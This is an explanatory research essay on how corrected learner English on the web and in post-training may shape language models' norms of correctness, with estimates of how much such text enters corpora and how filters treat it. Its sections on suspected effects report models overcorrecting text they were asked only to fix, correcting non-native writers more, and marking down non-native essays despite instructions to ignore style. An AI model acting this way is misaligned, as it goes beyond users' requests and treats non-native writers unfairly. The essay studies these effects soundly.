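# How corrected learner writing in training data shapes what language models treat as correct English

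## Learner writing, its correction, and how a language model learns from text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn English from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text, including exam essays, homework, and diary entries on language-exchange sites, was written by people who are still learning the language. Some of it comes with corrections, because a teacher or volunteer has put a better wording beside the learner's own, or a note on what went wrong. Such pages, called correction text here, show how people write, as ordinary prose does, but they also record someone's judgment of how those people should have written. Correction text may therefore have helped shape what language models treat as good English.

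A learner corpus is an organised collection of learners' writing or speech. According to Gilquin's *Learner Corpora* (2020), the first ones appeared about thirty years after the first general corpora of the 1960s, and most contain written English, often argumentative essays. Learners usually write these texts as exercises rather than to communicate something. A good corpus also records each writer's age, years of study and first language (L1). A language learned later is called an L2.

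*BLiSS 1.0* (Gao, Salhan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one such record from its collection of learner sentences for testing language models. The learner, whose first language is Vietnamese, was writing about playing sports at level C1 (advanced, the second highest of six levels on the common European scale). The learner wrote "There are a lot of benefits when we play the sports." The correction reads "There are a lot of benefits when we play sports." The record labels the deletion of "the" as the removal of an unnecessary determiner.

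### Who corrects, and how far they go

Correctors work under different instructions. For the NUCLE corpus, two annotators marked errors in essays by students at the National University of Singapore, using a list of 27 error codes. For the FCE corpus, a single rater marked scripts from a Cambridge English exam, using about 80 codes. *Lang-8 Learner Corpora*, by Mizumoto, Tajiri and colleagues, gathers learner blog entries from Lang-8, a social network whose members corrected one another however they liked, without codes.

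In *JFLEG*, Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) connect these working conditions to the kind of corrections people make. A corrector who has to assign a code to every change tends to make minimal edits, which repair clear errors and leave the rest of the wording alone. A corrector without that restriction can also make fluency edits, which replace acceptable wording with something a native speaker would find more natural. One of their learners wrote "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it". The minimal edit gives "They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it", which is grammatical but rather odd. The fluency edit gives "They just create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it". For the sentence about sports, the minimal edit deletes "the". A fluency edit might produce "Playing sports has a lot of benefits", although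 nothing was wrong with the rest of the original.

In their survey of grammatical error correction (the task of turning a text with errors into a corrected text, usually by computer), Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2022) call fluent corrections more desirable than minimal ones, though they note that most corpora follow the minimal principle. They also find the two hard to separate, since every fluent correction contains the minimal ones. According to the survey, researchers increasingly define the task by whatever the annotators of the standard corpora happened to mark as errors, which includes spelling and word choice as well as grammar.

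Annotators often disagree about how to correct a sentence. To build JFLEG, Napoles and colleagues collected four corrections of each of 1,511 sentences from crowdworkers in the United States. At least two of the four corrections were identical for only 36% of the sentences. On average, two corrections of the same sentence differed by 15 characters, slightly more than a correction differed from the learner's original (13 characters).

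A corrector has to guess what the writer meant. Bryant and colleagues point out that "I like the ice cream" contains an error only if the writer meant ice cream in general; it would be correct for a diner comparing two desserts. Likewise, "play the sports" would be correct in an essay that had just listed the sports offered at a school. Corpus linguists call the corrected version the "target hypothesis", and Gilquin describes a corpus of learner German, Falko, that can store several competing hypotheses for one sentence. Most correction text on the web gives a single answer without mentioning that it depends on a guess.

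### Errors that follow a pattern

The surplus "the" appears in this literature as far back as *The Significance of Learner's Errors* (Corder, 1967), which discusses a learner who says "I want to know the English", most likely meaning the language and not the people. Corder, an applied linguist at Edinburgh, treated such sentences as data, while teachers of the time tended to treat them as a nuisance or as proof of poor teaching. When a two-year-old says "This mummy chair", adults take it as a sign of how far the child has come, not as a fault. A child who says "I seed him" must be applying a rule rather than copying an adult.

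Corder distinguished mistakes from errors, which everyday English treats as the same thing. A mistake is a slip caused by tiredness, a lapse of memory or strong feeling. Native speakers make mistakes too, and can usually correct them as soon as they notice. An error is systematic and shows the state of the learner's knowledge at that moment, which Corder called "transitional competence". Corder conceded that the distinction is not easy to apply. In Gilquin's example, Chinese-speaking learners in one large corpus write "informations" more often in timed essays than in untimed ones. Time pressure would be expected to produce slips, but "informations" follows a rule (English nouns take -s in the plural) too neatly to be an accident.

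Five years later, Larry Selinker named the learner's system "interlanguage", the term still used today. In his 1972 paper, translated into Portuguese as *Interlíngua* (Selinker, 2020), he observed that learners trying to express a meaning in the new language mostly do not produce what a native speaker would have produced for the same meaning. He concluded that their sentences must come from a separate linguistic system.

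Selinker named five processes that shape learner language. Learners carry over features of their L1. They overextend rules of the new language, as in "What did he intended to say?". They pick up quirks of their training. Serbo-Croatian speakers, for example, said "he" for both men and women, though their own language distinguishes the two, apparently because their textbooks drilled only "he". Learners also simplify the language to learn it. Finally, they settle on ways to make themselves understood in conversation, as when two elderly Russian speakers systematically left out articles, perhaps because stopping to think about grammar made their listeners impatient. Some of the resulting forms "fossilize", meaning they come back long after the learner seemed to have dropped them.

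Often we cannot tell which process produced a given sentence, as Selinker admitted. Lavoie, in *The Processes Involved in the Formation of Interlanguage*, traces "I went to shopping", a common error among Japanese learners, to drills that always translate the particle *ni* as "to", but allows that there may be other causes. A learner who has met "play the piano" and "play the guitar" has quite a good reason to write "play the sports".

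Despite these doubts, learner errors do cluster. In Gao and colleagues' collection, missing and unnecessary determiners together make up about 30% of the items, and the five most common error types make up about two thirds. Their selection procedure kept only a small fraction of the raw sentences, so these shares don't measure how common each error is in learner English overall. A statistical model can learn a deviation that thousands of writers share in the same kinds of places, but it would learn very little from random noise.

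### Prediction, surprisal and the two stages of training

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in a vast body of text. Nobody labels sentences as right or wrong, so any sense of correctness the model has after pretraining takes the form of probabilities.

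Researchers read those probabilities through a quantity called surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. With logarithms to base 2, a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. To score a whole sentence *s*, Gao and colleagues average over its tokens and get bits per token:

$$\mathrm{BPT}(s) = -\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s|}\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

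Here |*s*| is the number of tokens, and the term after the logarithm is the probability of token *w* at position *t*, given the tokens before it. A low score means the model assigns the sentence a high probability.

A likely sentence is not necessarily correct, because a frequent error can have a lower surprisal than a rare but correct phrase. In the running example, suppose that the corrected sentence has 11 tokens, counting the full stop, and a total surprisal of 33 bits, an average of 3 bits per token. The learner's version has one more token. Its average is higher only if the extra "the", together with any change in the surprisal of the words after it, adds more than 3 bits. After "when we play", the word "the" may well have a low surprisal, since people play the piano or the game. In that case, the increase has to come mainly from "sports", an unusual word after "play the". That increase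 would be smaller if enough learners in the training data had written "play the sports".

When a page contains a learner's sentence and its correction, the model learns to predict both. Training on the learner's sentence makes "play the sports" slightly more likely, at least on similar pages. The model also learns that a correction of this phrase removes "the". The training objective does not determine how far either pattern will carry over to other writing, such as an email the model later drafts for someone.

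Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on instructions with example answers, and on judgments about which of two answers is better. They often use those judgments to train a second model, the reward model, whose scores guide the first model's training. The people who write the examples and make the judgments have their own ideas about good English, so an assistant's preference for a certain wording may come from either pretraining or post-training.

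### Norms, and what a model can do with them

A prescriptive norm is a rule about how people ought to write, not a description of how they do. A standard variety is the form of a language that schools, publishers and examiners treat as the reference. English has more than one, and Bryant and colleagues note that changing "dreamed" to "dreamt" may suit British English but be wrong for American English. Crowdworkers on JFLEG had to make each sentence sound natural "to a native speaker of (American) English". World Englishes are established varieties, such as Indian, Nigerian and Singapore English, whose speakers have their own norms.

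Scholars disagree about whether World Englishes count as learner language. Gilquin excludes them from learner corpora because they belong to countries where English has official status. Selinker had used Indian English as an example of interlanguage. His colleague Keith Brown objected that its social standing put it in a different category, and Selinker accepted this as a sociolinguistic point but maintained that the psychology was the same. Selinker's 1972 paper includes "I am feeling thirsty" among its learner forms, though many native speakers would accept that sentence today. When a model is trained on text that marks such a sentence as wrong, the text usually gives the correction without mentioning this disagreement.

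A model may know a norm, prefer it or impose it. It knows the norm if it can tell which wordings comply, prefers it if it follows the norm unprompted in its own writing, and imposes it if it changes other people's wording to comply. A model might know that "dreamt" is good British English, write "dreamed" itself, and still leave a British writer's "dreamt" alone. Knowledge, preference and imposition therefore need separate tests. Researchers can test knowledge by comparing surprisals or asking the model directly, preference by sampling its free writing, and imposition by counting the changes it makes to someone else's text.

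*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark covering many languages, found that most models translated competently in well-resourced languages, but the same models did little better than chance at judging whether a sentence was grammatical. They tended to accept errors. Yet models that revise learners' English have a reputation for changing too much. A model can apparently accept too many errors when judging sentences and still make too many changes when editing them, so neither tendency is a safe guide to the other. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) reports that language models typically reformulate a learner's sentence at once, often without prompting the learner to repair it. Corder had warned against relying on this kind of correction, because a learner who is given the right form no longer gets to test other guesses.

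### Three suspected effects

Each suspicion about correction text combines a claim about what models do with a claim about why they do it. Testing the first claim requires careful measurement of existing models. A test of the second would ideally compare two models trained identically, except that one never saw correction text.

Where standard varieties or World Englishes differ, and each wording is acceptable somewhere, models assign higher probability to the forms of one prescriptive variety and use them in their own writing. The causal claim is that correction text strengthens this preference beyond what the quantity of text in that variety would produce on its own.

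When asked to fix only errors, language models also change wording that was already acceptable, which is called overcorrection. They do this more often for non-native writers than for native writers whose text is equally correct. A fair test has to hold the request constant, because a rewrite that the writer asked for is not overcorrection. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) cites earlier work by Loem and colleagues in which the wording of the prompt alone moved GPT models between minimal and fluency edits. Scoring matters too. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that the usual benchmarks for minimal edits weigh precision (the share of a system's changes that are right) above recall (the share of errors it catches), on the view that a wrong change is worse than a missed error. The proposed cause of overcorrection is that models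 learned it from correctors who rewrote freely.

One claim is that models asked to judge only the substance of a text give a higher score to the more fluent of two versions that make the same points. A stronger claim is that they prefer a weak argument in polished English to a sound one with learner errors. Correction text would contribute to this bias if models had learned from it to treat non-native wording as a sign of poor quality in general. A simple test of the weaker claim is to give a model two copies of an essay on the benefits of exercise, one with "play the sports" throughout and one with "play sports", and compare the marks it gives the argument.

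## Three explanations of where a model's standard of correctness comes from

If a model gives the lower mark to the essay with "play the sports", it has learned in training to treat the phrase as a fault. It may have learned this from corrections by teachers and volunteers. Or "play sports" may simply have been far more common than "play the sports" in the uncorrected text it was trained on. Or the model could already distinguish the two forms before post-training, and may have learned to act on the difference only then, from people who preferred polished answers. All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about how models will behave.

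### Correction text teaches the norm

Researchers who study how children learn to speak distinguish positive evidence, which shows what is acceptable in a language, from negative evidence, which shows what is not. Almost everything on the web is positive evidence. A news article, for example, includes the sentences its writer kept but not the ones they deleted. A correction page shows the rejected wording next to its replacement. Correction text is therefore one of the few sources from which a model could learn that a phrase is wrong and not just unusual, so a small amount of it might have a large effect on what the model treats as correct.

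Nobody seems to have defended this explanation in full. In *Speaking of Language*, Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) raise a closely related question. They list among their field's open questions how much of a model's behaviour on tasks about language comes from metalanguage in its pretraining data. Metalanguage is language about language, and it includes dictionaries, grammar books and the forums where learners ask about usage. The case for correction text is therefore pieced together here from narrower findings, starting with what a model could learn from a single page through next-token prediction.

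A learner on a language-exchange site might write "There are a lot of benefits when we play the sports." A volunteer might reply by retyping the sentence without "the" and adding "We don't use 'the' here unless you mean particular sports." A model pretrained on this post is trained to predict the learner's sentence, the correction and the comment.

Training on the learner's sentence makes the error slightly more probable, while training on the corrected sentence makes it less probable, as would training on any ordinary page that contains "play sports".

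Ordinary pages don't show the step from a learner's sentence to its correction. Most of the volunteer's version repeats the learner's, so a model that has learned to copy can easily predict nearly every token of it. The hard token is "sports", which appears where an exact copy would have "the". To predict it well, the model has to work out which part of the learner's sentence the volunteer was going to change. Training tends to adjust a model most where its predictions are worst, so much of what it learns from the corrected sentence should concern the edit.

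The volunteer's comment adds a verdict and, in this case, a reason. To predict "We don't use" and the words after it, a model has to connect the phrase with disapproval and with the difference between sports in general and particular ones. This trains the model to make statements about English, which may or may not carry over to writing it. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) raises the possibility that a model uses "an entirely different system" for explicit questions about language than for normal text. Schneider and Anastasopoulos make a similar point against a US judge who thought that models' huge training data would let them report how ordinary people use words. A model can pick up a usage without being able to describe it on request. Text that puts a usage next to a comment on it is the most likely kind to connect the two abilities, if any text can.

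If models learned only from how often each form appears, correction text would weaken their preference for the standard form. Suppose that ordinary text contains "play sports" 64 times for every "play the sports". A model that matched those frequencies would give the standard form an advantage of log₂ 64, or 6 bits of surprisal. Each correction page adds one instance of each form, so adding one page for every existing "play the sports" would lower the ratio from 64:1 to 65:2 and the advantage to about 5 bits. The explanation therefore works only if models also learn from the arrangement of the page, in which the later wording replaces the earlier one.

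Models can learn from corrected errors without often repeating them, at least in mathematics. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on computer-generated word problems with step-by-step solutions. In some training sets, a program inserted false starts, in which a step began to define a quantity that could not yet be worked out and a special token then withdrew it. Models trained on false starts did better than those trained on error-free solutions, even though they trained on fewer problems because the total number of tokens was the same. The training problems had at most 15 operations. On problems with 23, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free solutions to 94% when the program inserted a false start with a probability of one half. The models rarely made such errors themselves, withdrawing fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average after training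 with an insertion rate of 20%. *RetrySQL* (2025) applied the same idea to database queries and found a smaller gain, of up to 4 percentage points.

This result may not carry over to English, because the errors in the maths problems were random. Ye and colleagues explain that when wrong steps are scattered over many possibilities, each one is rare, so a model is still likely to write a correct step. Learner errors, such as the surplus "the", recur in the same places, so a model could well learn them as patterns. The withdrawal token also came immediately after each error and was always accurate, whereas a volunteer's correction may come three paragraphs later and may rest on a bad guess about what the learner meant.

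Other experiments have attached the label more directly. *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples* (2020) changed "is" to "are" in "An industrial park with several companies is located", and added terms to the training objective so that models would learn that the changed version was wrong. Ordinary pretraining has no such terms, so a volunteer's "we don't say this" is just more text to predict. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, came closer to the situation on the web. They used a reward model to score the pretraining text, and trained language models to predict each passage given its score. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. However, their labels were systematic and covered the training text, while correctors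 on the web label a few pages in their own words.

### The mass of ordinary text sets the norm

The rival explanation does not require corrections. Pretraining alone leads a model to assign high probability to common wordings and low probability to rare ones. On this view, "play the sports" has a high surprisal because, like a misprint, it is rarely written. The idea has a precedent in linguistics. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) cites Noam Chomsky's argument that people acquire their language from positive evidence alone. If children can learn without negative evidence, a model that reads vastly more than any child hears might too.

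The maths experiments offer some support too. Ye and colleagues found that models pretrained only on correct solutions already contained the information needed to recognise a wrong step. A small add-on trained to read the models' internal states could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute, though it caught only about 60% of the mistakes the models themselves had made. Correcting errors was harder to learn. Light fine-tuning on errors and corrections did not significantly improve the accuracy of models pretrained only on error-free text, and the researchers had to retrain all of the weights to get the benefit. If English works similarly, ordinary text is enough for a model to learn to notice that a phrase is wrong, and correction text matters more for learning how to fix it.

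Learner English provides more direct evidence. Some of the models that Gao and colleagues tested were small bilingual ones trained on speech addressed to children, 10 million words of it in English plus another language. Four of these models preferred the learner's sentence to the corrected one in only 14% to 29% of cases. They had presumably never seen a corrected essay, although parents do sometimes rephrase what a child has said. Evidently, a fairly modest amount of ordinary language can produce a preference for the standard form over typical learner errors. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) reports that American forms are both more frequent in pretraining corpora and easier for models to predict, so the same mechanism would explain a preference for American English over other standard varieties.

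The difficulty is that common usage is not always considered correct. Many native speakers write "could of" for "could have", and many careful writers split infinitives, which some schoolteachers would mark as wrong. If a model calls split infinitives wrong when asked but uses them freely in its own prose, that judgment is very unlikely to have come from how often people split them.

A defender of the frequency explanation has two replies. First, models learn how frequency varies with context. "Could of" is common in casual comments and very rare in newspapers, and a model can use this difference as a fairly good substitute for information about correctness. Second, people who complain about split infinitives mostly write for other native speakers, in style guides and letters to the editor, so their complaints are commentary on usage but not corrections of learners. Even when a model's judgment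 must have come from commentary rather than usage, then, it need not have come from learner corrections. Evidence for the influence of learner corrections would have to come from errors that native speakers seldom make or discuss, such as "discuss about the problem".

### Post-training and the wording of requests set the norm

Given the first half of a learner's essay, a model that has only been pretrained will tend to continue in something like the learner's English, because that is what usually comes next. An assistant given the same half-essay may return a polished version. The model had already learned the standard in pretraining, so post-training must have added the tendency to apply it.

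This could happen without anyone intending it. If raters tend to choose the answer that reads better, the reward model will give higher scores to fluent text. The assistant will then learn to produce such text whatever the request, even when a user only wanted the errors fixed. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* attributes models' overly fluent corrections to the next-token objective together with the flexibility that models gain from training on instructions.

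A natural experiment suggests that raters can influence a model's English. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found that the base versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 were about equally close to Nigerian English, but post-training moved LLaMA 2 towards it and LLaMA 3.1 away from it. A large annotation company closed its platform in Nigeria between the two releases. However, it is an inference that Nigerian raters worked on LLaMA 2, and other parts of post-training may also have changed.

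*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) varied the reward used to train small models of child language. A reward based on adults' requests for clarification made the models' sentences more grammatical, while one based on affective feedback made them less grammatical. A reward can therefore improve or worsen a model's grammar even when it is not based on grammar.

Still, a change during post-training does not prove that raters' tastes caused it. Developers also train assistants on example answers, and Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms were in the majority in all 21 post-training datasets they examined. The frequency explanation might therefore also account for a stronger American preference after post-training.

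The wording of a request, even a single word, can also bring in a standard. "Proofread this paragraph" and "Indicate the grammatical errors in this paragraph" serve much the same need in practice, as Schneider and Anastasopoulos observe, but the first leaves a model free to decide how much to change. In *Do language models practice what they preach?*, Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024) had nine models choose between words such as "they", "she" and "he" for a named person. When the models were told to use "correct" or "natural" language, their use of singular "they" was closer to their use when told to sound conservative than to their use when told to sound progressive. The word "correct" seems to bring in the attitudes of the people who use it. The researchers conclude that models' judgments about language are more than a noisy copy of their ordinary usage.

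In a second experiment, Watson and colleagues found that merely pointing out a choice of words often made models pick the gender-neutral one more frequently, even Llama models without any instruction training. The wording of a request can therefore have its own effect, through associations from pretraining. This means the explanation makes two claims, one about vague requests and one about habits that raters train into a model, and either could be true without the other. Precise requests should solve the problem if vagueness causes it, but a trained habit could survive even the clearest instruction. Such a habit may explain why *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) found that models marked down essays with non-native phrasing despite explicit instructions to ignore style.

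### Several standards, and a guess about the writer

All three explanations become more complicated if a model has more than one standard. It very likely does, because the best prediction of the next word depends on who is writing. Let *z* stand for the kind of writer and *c* for the text so far. The probability of the next word *w* is then an average over the possible kinds of writer:

$$p(w \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(w \mid c, z)$$

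Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" follows "when we play" 10% of the time in edited prose and 30% of the time in learners' essays. If the text so far suggests a 10% chance that the writer is a learner, "the" has a probability of 0.12 and a surprisal of 3.1 bits. After a paragraph full of missing articles, that chance might be 90%, which raises the probability of "the" to 0.28 and lowers its surprisal to 1.8 bits. The surprisal falls because the model's estimate of the writer has changed, even though its knowledge of English has not.

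Models do pick up the necessary information. In *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), a simple classifier reading the internal states of nine models could tell African American English from standard American versions of the same questions with about 99% accuracy or higher. This doesn't mean that a model acts on the information. Gao and colleagues found a hint that models also have expectations about particular learners. They moved each learner's error to a less natural place in the sentence, as in "when the we play sports", and checked which version a model rated more likely. A French–English model rated the real error more likely in 68% of all cases, but in 82% of those where the learner's first language was French. It may have learned this from French itself, without ever having read a French learner's English.

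A model with several standards needs a cue to choose between them. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) argues for labeling undesirable text and leaving it in the pretraining data, so that a model can learn from it without imitating it later. Correction pages already have rough labels, such as the word "Corrected" or a volunteer's name. A model could learn both the learner's English and the corrector's, each under its own cue.

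The model's guess about the writer could then have opposite effects on different tasks. When continuing a learner's text, the model would produce more learner-like wording. When asked to correct the text, it might instead imitate the volunteer. Writing like this usually came with many corrections in the training data, so the model would tend to make many, even in correct sentences. Fine-tuning can certainly have this effect. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, a model trained only on sentences with errors had a precision of 61%, compared with 69% when the training data also included sentences that needed no change. This would explain the suspected tendency of models to correct non-native writers more than equally accurate native ones. One could test this by giving a model the same correct sentence twice and changing only the information in the prompt about the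 writer's first language.

### What each explanation predicts

The most useful comparison is between two forms that are equally rare in ordinary text, one that correctors often mark and one they hardly ever mention. If only frequency matters, a model should treat them alike. Comparing base models with post-trained ones is less informative about correction text, since under both pretraining explanations, a base model should already have a preference.

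| Source of the standard | Rare forms that correctors often mark, against equally rare forms that they ignore | Base models against post-trained models | Effect of clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction text | Models condemn and repair the often-marked forms more reliably | The difference is already there in base models, especially in text laid out as a correction | Fewer changes of style, but the often-marked forms still go |
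| Ordinary text | No difference | Base models already prefer common forms, and post-training changes this only as far as its data have different frequencies | Naming a variety shifts the choice, but common forms remain the default elsewhere |
| Post-training and requests | No difference in base models; assistants change whatever raters found awkward | The habit of rewriting appears or grows in post-training, and varies with the raters | A large drop in overcorrection if vague requests caused it, a smaller one if raters did |

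## How much learner and correction text reaches the training data

Correction text can teach a model a norm only if the model was trained on it. The makers of the leading models do not publish their training data, and nobody seems to have counted the correction text in open corpora. Any estimate is therefore rough, based on the size of the known collections of learner writing and how easily a web crawler could have reached them.

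### Open pages and licensed collections

The best documented source is the language-exchange site Lang-8. Mizumoto and colleagues compiled a corpus of 580,549 entries from it in 80 languages, including 237,843 in English. They offer the corpus for research and education only, and ask commercial developers to contact Lang-8. They also published the web addresses of 334,379 entries, which suggests that anyone could open those pages. If so, a crawler could have copied the entries and their corrections directly from the site, regardless of the corpus's terms.

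Lang-8 held far more text than its public corpus. *Reaching Human-level Performance in Automatic Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) used 1.11 million public pairs of learner and corrected sentences, plus another 2.87 million collected directly from the site. In many pairs, however, the two sentences are identical. *A Neural Grammatical Error Correction System Built On Better Pre-training* (2019) kept only 575,000 of the public pairs after discarding duplicates and unchanged sentences. *Enhancing Grammatical Error Detection using BERT with Cleaned Lang-8 Dataset* (2024) found no change in 42% of the 2.35 million pairs in a larger release, which is available through a request form. Some of those sentences were presumably fine, while others had errors that the volunteer missed or ignored.

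EFCAMDAT, a Cambridge database of writing from an online English school, has more learner text than the public Lang-8 corpus. The cleaned version contains 45.39 million words by learners of 198 nationalities, mostly at beginner levels, according to *Does Continued Pretraining on a Learner Corpus Improve Automated Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, 2026). Nguyen calls it open-access, but crawlers can't necessarily read a database that researchers can download.

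Cambridge University Press & Assessment controls access to several corrected collections. Its Cambridge Learner Corpus has 1.37 million sentence pairs but is proprietary. Applicants for the Write & Improve corpus, which comes from a website where learners practise writing, must accept licence terms. *Towards better language representation in Natural Language Processing* (Masciolini, Caines and colleagues, 2025) describes a twelve-language dataset that includes 5,050 of the Write & Improve essays, each with one minimal correction. The dataset's terms restrict redistribution, commercial use and use with proprietary models that run on a company's servers.

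Exam essays add little text. The FCE corpus has 1,244 scripts, and Nguyen also used a public set of 1,274 IELTS test essays from Kaggle, a data-sharing site. The IELTS essays have scores but no corrections, so they would give a model examples of learner English without showing what was wrong with it.

Some licensed text still reaches the web because researchers print examples of it in papers that anyone can read. The sentence about playing sports is one of these examples.

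Question sites, forums and grammar lessons are mostly open to crawlers, and together they may well contain more text than all of these corpora, though their size is the least certain. The Stack Exchange network, for example, has a site for people learning English. A lesson on articles might give a correction just by printing "play the sports" with a cross beside it and "play sports" with a tick.

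### The share of a web corpus

The public Lang-8 pairs contain about 25 million words. Napoles and colleagues put the average sentence at 56 characters. At five characters per word, counting the space, 1.11 million learner sentences come to about 12.5 million words, and the corrected versions double that. C4, the web corpus on which Google trained its T5 model, has about 156 billion tokens. Counting each word as one token, which makes the share slightly too low, gives

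$$\frac{25 \times 10^6}{156 \times 10^9} \approx 0.00016 = 0.016\%$$

The same calculation for EFCAMDAT gives 0.029%. Newer corpora are much larger. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu, a subset of educational pages, has 1.3 trillion. The table gives the size of each collection in words per million tokens of the web corpus.

| Web corpus | Tokens | Public Lang-8 pairs | EFCAMDAT |
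|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 156 billion | 160 | 290 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 19 | 35 |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 1.7 | 3 |

These figures compare sizes and do not measure what the training corpora contain. Most of EFCAMDAT may be in none of them. The Lang-8 column probably underestimates the total amount of correction text. Including the extra pairs that researchers collected from the site would raise it to about 90 million words, or 0.06% of C4. That total still excludes all other sites, as well as comments such as "We don't use 'the' here", which are not sentence pairs.

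*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, using small classifiers trained on a large model's labels. Question-and-answer forums on all subjects made up 0.8% of the tokens, which limits how much informal correction they could contain. For correction text from these forums to make up 0.1% of the corpus, one in eight of their tokens would have to concern learners' English, which seems far too many.

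This doesn't give the total amount of learner and correction text, because learners also get corrections in comment sections and on blogs. Grammar lessons are hard to isolate too, since the scheme puts linguistics under literature and teaching under education and jobs. A list of well-known learner sites wouldn't be enough for a count either. In the same 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues found 18,500 web domains with more than a thousand pages each and 14.7 million with fewer.

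One could instead search an open corpus for pages that contain two nearly identical sentences close together, along with words such as "should be", but false matches would be a problem. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Data Caricatures* when they used a classifier to look for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, in 12 open corpora. Native speakers checked a sample from C4. They found features of the variety in only 45% of the texts in the best group, and in only 23% of those where the classifier was most confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or artists' names. A detector for learner English would need the same kind of check.

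Correction text's share of the whole corpus may also be the wrong measure, because most of a web corpus has no bearing on whether to write "discuss the problem" or "discuss about the problem". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "discuss about" occurs 100,000 times in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and that 10,000 of those occurrences stand beside a correction. Correction text would then be a tiny part of the corpus but a tenth of the evidence about that phrase. For the errors that correctors mark most often, correction text may therefore make up more of the relevant evidence than the table suggests, but only experiments can show whether such small amounts change a model.

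### What filters remove

A crawled page still has to pass through filters. *GneissWeb* describes how FineWeb's developers blocked adult sites, kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English, used rules to remove repetitive and low-quality pages, and dropped near-duplicates.

The rules against repetition are meant to catch spam and boilerplate, but they could also remove correction pages, because a corrected copy of a diary entry repeats the original almost word for word. This is an inference from how the rules work, and nobody seems to have tested it.

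The evidence about language identification is better. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves. One language classifier, set to remove the 5% of pages that looked least English, removed 9% of the pages on sites by language teachers. It was also 2.4 times more likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia than with Northern Europe. Part of the reason was that the filters score each page as a whole, and some pages were in more than one language, as an English diary entry with a volunteer's comments in Japanese would be.

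Quality filters go further and try to recognise good text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. They trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and popular web articles, which served as examples of high quality, from random web pages. It gives a document *d* the score

$$P(\text{high quality} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

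Here *x* measures how often a given word or pair of neighbouring words occurs in the document, *w* is the weight that the classifier learned for that word or pair, and *b* is a constant. GPT-3's developers then sampled documents according to their scores, so low-scoring documents were less likely to be included but were not always excluded.

A single error has little effect on a filter of this kind. In the essay about sports, the extra "the" replaces the pair "play sports" with "play the" and "the sports", and adds one more "the". That changes the sum very little. Words related to the topic affect it more because they occur throughout the essay.

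Gururangan and colleagues tested the filter on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' scores and depended far more on the essay question. Their regression predicts a score of about 0.74 for a middling essay on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, and between 0.03 and 0.21 for one on any of the other questions. The question about travelling in a group, which tends to bring out personal stories, was near the bottom. Many learner essays therefore scored low, but apparently not because of their English. The test included no essays by native speakers on the same questions, so it cannot show whether the filter gives learners lower scores than native speakers.

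The same researchers scored 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers and found higher scores for schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas. Each factor had a modest effect, and the measured factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. The researchers argue that any choice of texts as examples of good writing involves a language ideology, a set of often unspoken beliefs about whose language is worth more. GPT-3's developers may only have wanted to remove junk, but their choice of examples also determined whose writing would count as good.

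Lucy and colleagues confirmed that such classifiers act largely as topic filters. In nearly every case, the filters kept pages by individuals at a higher rate than pages by organisations. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. The result makes it harder to argue that filters simply penalise unpolished prose.

A filter based on perplexity should be more sensitive to errors, because unusual word sequences directly increase perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. This kind of filter measures perplexity with a small model trained on Wikipedia and removes the pages with the highest values. In *AboutMe*, the topic rankings from the perplexity filter and the classifier had a correlation of only 0.38, even though both were trained on Wikipedia.

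More recent filters use other examples of good text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the classifier for DCLM, an open corpus and benchmark, is trained with synthetic instruction data and top-rated answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations as its "good" examples. The "bad" examples are random web pages, many of which are well formed, as *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out. The classifier is therefore more likely to learn to recognize helpful answers than correct English. Wettig and colleagues found that DCLM's filter raised the share of question-and-answer forums from 0.8% to 2.6%, while FineWeb-Edu's, which uses a language model's ratings of educational value, raised it to 1.2%. Both filters also increased the shares of tutorials and knowledge articles.

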